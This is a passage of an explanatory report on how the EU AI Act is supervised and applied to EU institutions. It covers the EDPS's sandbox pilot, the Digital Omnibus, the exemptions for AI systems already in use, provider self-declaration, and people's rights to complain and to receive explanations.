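The shortage also affects the EDPS's plans for a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which developers test an AI system under a regulator's guidance before it goes into use. The Act requires Member States to have one, but under Article 57(3) the EDPS may choose whether to set one up. In October 2025 the EDPS launched a pilot rather than a full sandbox. Participation is voluntary, and the EDPS gives priority to systems that many institutions use, that carry higher risks or that raise new legal questions. Wiewiórowski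 said the pilot was also meant to test whether the EDPS could run a full sandbox "with its current technical and human capabilities".

A sandbox would add to the conflict described above, because the EDPS could advise on a biometric system during development, certify it and later inspect it.

### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Office

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, changed little in the EDPS's powers. It restates the EDPS's power to set up a sandbox and adds that, for this purpose, the rules on national authorities apply to the EDPS. It also adds to the Act a requirement that the AI Office have adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure, but adds no such requirement for the EDPS.

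The more important change is that the Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive authority over many AI systems that run on a general-purpose model made by the same company or group, typically a chatbot running on its maker's own model. Since most AI in the institutions is generative, this could have taken away a large part of the EDPS's work.

Recital 31 states that the AI Office's exclusive authority does not cover systems that EU institutions supply, put into service or use, because the EDPS supervises them. This matters most for the Commission, because the AI Office is part of it. Without the exclusion, the Office would supervise its own institution if the Commission developed a model and built an assistant for its staff on it.

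This safeguard appears only in a recital, which weakens it. Article 75(1), which defines the AI Office's authority, lists several exceptions, but the EU institutions are not among them. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so adding the institutions to that list would have removed the doubt about the EDPS's position. That position is still probably safe, because Article 74(9), which the Omnibus did not change, makes the EDPS the institutions' market surveillance authority.

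Supervision is less straightforward for chatbots that institutions buy from companies. An institution that merely uses one stays under the EDPS, since the AI Office supervises users only if they belong to the provider's group. The AI Office supervises the company that makes the chatbot for the version that everyone uses, but the recital leaves the same product to the EDPS when Parliament or an agency uses it. The two authorities could therefore disagree about whether the same software complies. In the Compass, which predates the Omnibus, the EDPS plans regular exchanges with the AI Office to keep their work consistent, but it insists on its independence, particularly when it supervises the Commission's systems.

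## Systems already in use, complaints and explanations

The high-risk rules that start in December 2027 will not apply to every high-risk system. The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted systems that were already on sale or in use when the Act began to apply, unless their design or intended purpose later changed significantly. In 2023 the EDPS objected that this test was unclear and that some high-risk systems might never come under the Act. It asked lawmakers to delete the exemption so that existing systems would have to comply from the same day as new ones. According to JD Supra, the request also covered the AI components of the EU's large-scale databases.

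The lawmakers kept the exemption, but they gave some of the older systems a deadline.

### The exemption in 2024 and 2026

The rules are in Article 111. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page shows the 2024 and 2026 wording together.

| Older systems | 2024 text | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI components of the EU's large-scale databases | If in service before 2 August 2027, must comply by 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |
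| Other high-risk systems for public authorities | If in service before 2 August 2026, must comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly | Same deadline, later cut-off |
| All other high-risk systems | If in service before 2 August 2026, exempt until the design changes significantly | Same exemption, later cut-off |

The new cut-off is the day the high-risk rules start. That is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus therefore gave companies 16 more months to bring Annex III systems under the exemption, and two more years for AI in regulated products.

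The databases in the first row include the Schengen Information System, which border guards and police use to look for wanted people and stolen goods, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. The 2021 proposal would have exempted their AI components indefinitely unless a change in the law governing a database led to a significant change in the AI. A fixed date is an improvement, although it comes more than four years after the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

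Under Recital 39 of the European Union's Omnibus, the exemption for systems already in use depends on when the provider first sold or supplied that type and model of system, so it also covers copies supplied to customers later. If a company sells one copy of a CV-ranking program in November 2027, it can still sell the same program to new employers in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not change the design. The bans in Article 5 apply to systems of any age.

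### A recruitment tool from 2025

Suppose an EU agency has used a commercial tool to rank job applications since early 2025. The tool is high-risk because Annex III, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), includes systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications". Its compliance date depends on the text and on whether the vendor rebuilds the tool in the meantime.

| | Design never changes | Vendor rebuilds the ranking model in March 2027 |
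|---|---|---|
| EDPS request, with the original start date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2024 text | 2 August 2030 | March 2027 |
| 2026 text | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Even with the postponed start date, the EDPS's approach would have brought the tool under the rules on 2 December 2027.

All the 2030 dates in the table depend on an EU agency being a "public authority", a term the Act does not define. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat the deadline without explaining whom it covers. One argument for excluding EU agencies is that Article 26(8), on registration, mentions public authorities and EU institutions separately, which would be unnecessary if one term included the other. However, the EDPS uses the phrase "EU public authorities and bodies" for the EU-level bodies on its Article 77 list. The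 Act's recitals also justify the deadline by public accountability, which matters as much for an EU agency as for a local authority.

The agency probably counts as a public authority, but only the Court of Justice can settle the point. If it does not, the tool has no deadline unless its design changes, which is the outcome the EDPS warned about. The Regulation's deadline for public authorities is 2 August 2030, although the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give it as 31 December 2030.

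### Why lawmakers allowed more time

The Act's recital on older systems, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the exemption on grounds of legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for those who use the systems. These reasons have some merit. The high-risk rules require records of how the provider chose and checked its training data, and a company that built its tool in 2019 may not have kept any. An employer can replace a CV-ranking program fairly easily, but a hospital may find it much harder to replace software that its emergency department relies on.

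These are good reasons for a transition period, but not for the exemption with no end date that private companies received. Lawmakers evidently thought that public authorities could comply by 2030. The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone. A vendor that discovers its tool marks down older applicants may have to redesign it to fix the problem, and could lose the exemption by doing so.

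The exemption may cover fewer systems over time, because software rarely stays the same for long. How fast this happens depends on what counts as a significant change, which the EDPS had wanted clarified. The recital equates it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, but many older systems never had such an assessment. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to the think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

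The high-risk rules were postponed for a separate reason. The technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready in time, so companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly what to do or whom to ask. The Commission wanted to tie the new start dates to the availability of standards and guidance. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which make it clear when the rules will apply.

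In their January 2026 joint opinion, excerpted on dataprotection.ro, the EDPS and EDPB acknowledged that some of these reasons might be "at least partially objective", but worried about the effect on fundamental rights. They asked the lawmakers to keep the delay short and to consider the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The lawmakers partly met the request on transparency. The Commission had proposed giving existing generators of synthetic content until 2 February 2027 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the final deadline was 2 December 2026.

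Wiewiórowski reacted mildly to the deal Parliament and the Council reached in May. He told reporters, "Obviously, I cannot be happy about the postponement of the deadlines," but recognised that some changes were necessary (Schröter, 2026, *AI, the European Data Protection Supervisor*).

### Exceptions and retraining

A new system can also escape the high-risk rules if its provider decides that it is not high-risk. In 2023 the Council and Parliament both wanted some exception for systems in high-risk areas that do little harm, and the EDPS urged them to keep it narrow. Article 6(3) allows an exception where a system poses no significant risk and does one of these things:

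- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgement
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

The exception could not cover the agency's ranking tool, because the tool profiles people, but it would probably cover a program that only converts CVs into one file format.

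The conditions are fairly tight, but providers decide whether their own products meet them, or "self-declare", as the law firm Freshfields puts it. The main check is that the provider must document its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database. In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, and the EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage providers to claim exemptions they were not entitled to. The lawmakers kept the duty but shortened the form. A provider must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarise its grounds, so anyone who wants to know them depends on an authority asking for them.

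The EDPS also wanted anyone who retrains a system to count as a provider, the role with most of the duties. Article 25(1) of the final law does not mention retraining, but it makes a company or public body the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk.

If the agency retrained its ranking tool on its own past hiring decisions, whether it became a provider would depend on whether the retraining was a substantial modification. It might well be, since the tool could pick up the biases of earlier recruiters. The rule is clearer for systems that keep learning in use. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider planned and documented in its initial assessment are not substantial modifications. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.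 Until they appear, an organisation that retrains a system has to judge for itself whether it has become a provider.

### Complaints, courts and explanations

The 2021 proposal gave people affected by AI no right to complain or to receive an explanation. The EDPS asked for both, along with rights to challenge the authority's decision in court, to obtain human intervention and, according to Crowell & Moring, to contest an output.

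Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the system has not affected them personally, so a trade union or campaign group can do so. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and follow its own procedures. The article sets no deadline, does not entitle the complainant to a decision, and creates no right to go to court if the authority does nothing.

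The EDPS had asked for explicit competence to receive complaints. Article 85 does not name it, but the EDPS can still receive complaints about the EU institutions because it is their market surveillance authority. In its March 2026 strategy, the EDPS listed a procedure for handling complaints among the things it still had to set up.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Other laws can restrict this right. The Act contains no individual right to human intervention or to contest an output. Its human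 oversight rules require someone to be able to intervene, but they don't entitle the affected person to demand it.

Data protection law fills some of these gaps. The GDPR applies to companies and most public bodies, and Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 has very similar rules for the EU institutions.

| Right the EDPS wanted | AI Act | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to an authority | Yes, for anyone | Yes, about one's own data |
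| Challenge the authority in court | No specific right | Yes, including when it fails to respond within three months |
| Human intervention | No | Yes, mainly for fully automated decisions |
| Contest the output | No | Yes, mainly for fully automated decisions |
| Explanation | Yes, for most Annex III uses | Yes, mainly for fully automated decisions |

Much therefore depends on whether a decision is fully automated. Suppose 400 people apply for a job at the agency and a recruiter opens only the 30 applications that the tool ranks highest. The tool has in effect rejected the other 370 candidates. They have a good argument that data protection law protects them, because the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The argument is much weaker if the recruiter reads all 400 applications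 with the tool's score beside each one, even though a low score may still have put the recruiter off a candidate.

Article 86 covers both situations, which is its main advantage over data protection law. But Article 111 exempts operators of older systems from all of the Act's high-risk rules, including the duty to explain, so this agency would not owe its candidates an explanation under the Act until August 2030. Applicants to an employer with a new tool will probably have the right to one from December 2027, when the classification that Article 86 depends on starts to apply.

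Most people harmed by an unfair ranking want someone to look at their application again, but they can't insist on that under the AI Act. One can defend the Act's limited rights on the ground that it is mainly a product safety law. An authority that checks whether toasters or lifts are safe uses complaints to find dangerous products, not to settle each buyer's dispute. That approach suits unfair rankings less well, because they harm particular people.

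### Data protection authorities as national supervisors

The EDPS wanted national data protection authorities to be in charge, including of complaints, because they were already dealing with AI under the GDPR and had experience enforcing fundamental rights.

The final Act lets Member States choose the supervisor, within some fixed rules. Under Article 74(8), as given by the European Commission, high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes must come under the data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions, including independence. The rule also covers biometric systems in those areas. The EDPS more or less got what it asked for where the state has most power over people. Elsewhere the Act often points to other supervisors. The financial supervisor normally checks a bank's credit scoring, and the existing product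 authorities check AI in medical devices. For a private employer's recruitment tool, the Member State can choose any authority.

In a July 2024 statement, the EDPB recommended that Member States name data protection authorities to oversee the systems in Article 74(8), and consider them for most other Annex III uses, especially where a system was likely to affect people's rights over their personal data. It also wanted these authorities to act as the single point of contact for the public.

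Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament in March 2026 that several Member States had given their data protection authorities a role, while others had not followed the model that the Act set for the EU institutions. Italy, for example, gave the main market surveillance role to its national cybersecurity agency. Wiewiórowski thought the most important reason for the difference was the scope of the market. A national authority may have to deal with anything from exam software to industrial products, and data protection staff have little experience of product testing.

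A data protection authority without a role under the Act keeps all its powers over personal data, including for AI systems that are not high-risk. When it requests documents under Article 77, the Omnibus now requires the market surveillance authority to hand them over without undue delay, and to get them from the company first if necessary.

Because supervision is divided, individuals may have to complain to two authorities. An Italian applicant who suspects that a company's ranking tool is biased may have to complain to the cybersecurity agency about the tool and to the data protection authority about the use of their data. An applicant to an EU agency can send both complaints to the EDPS.
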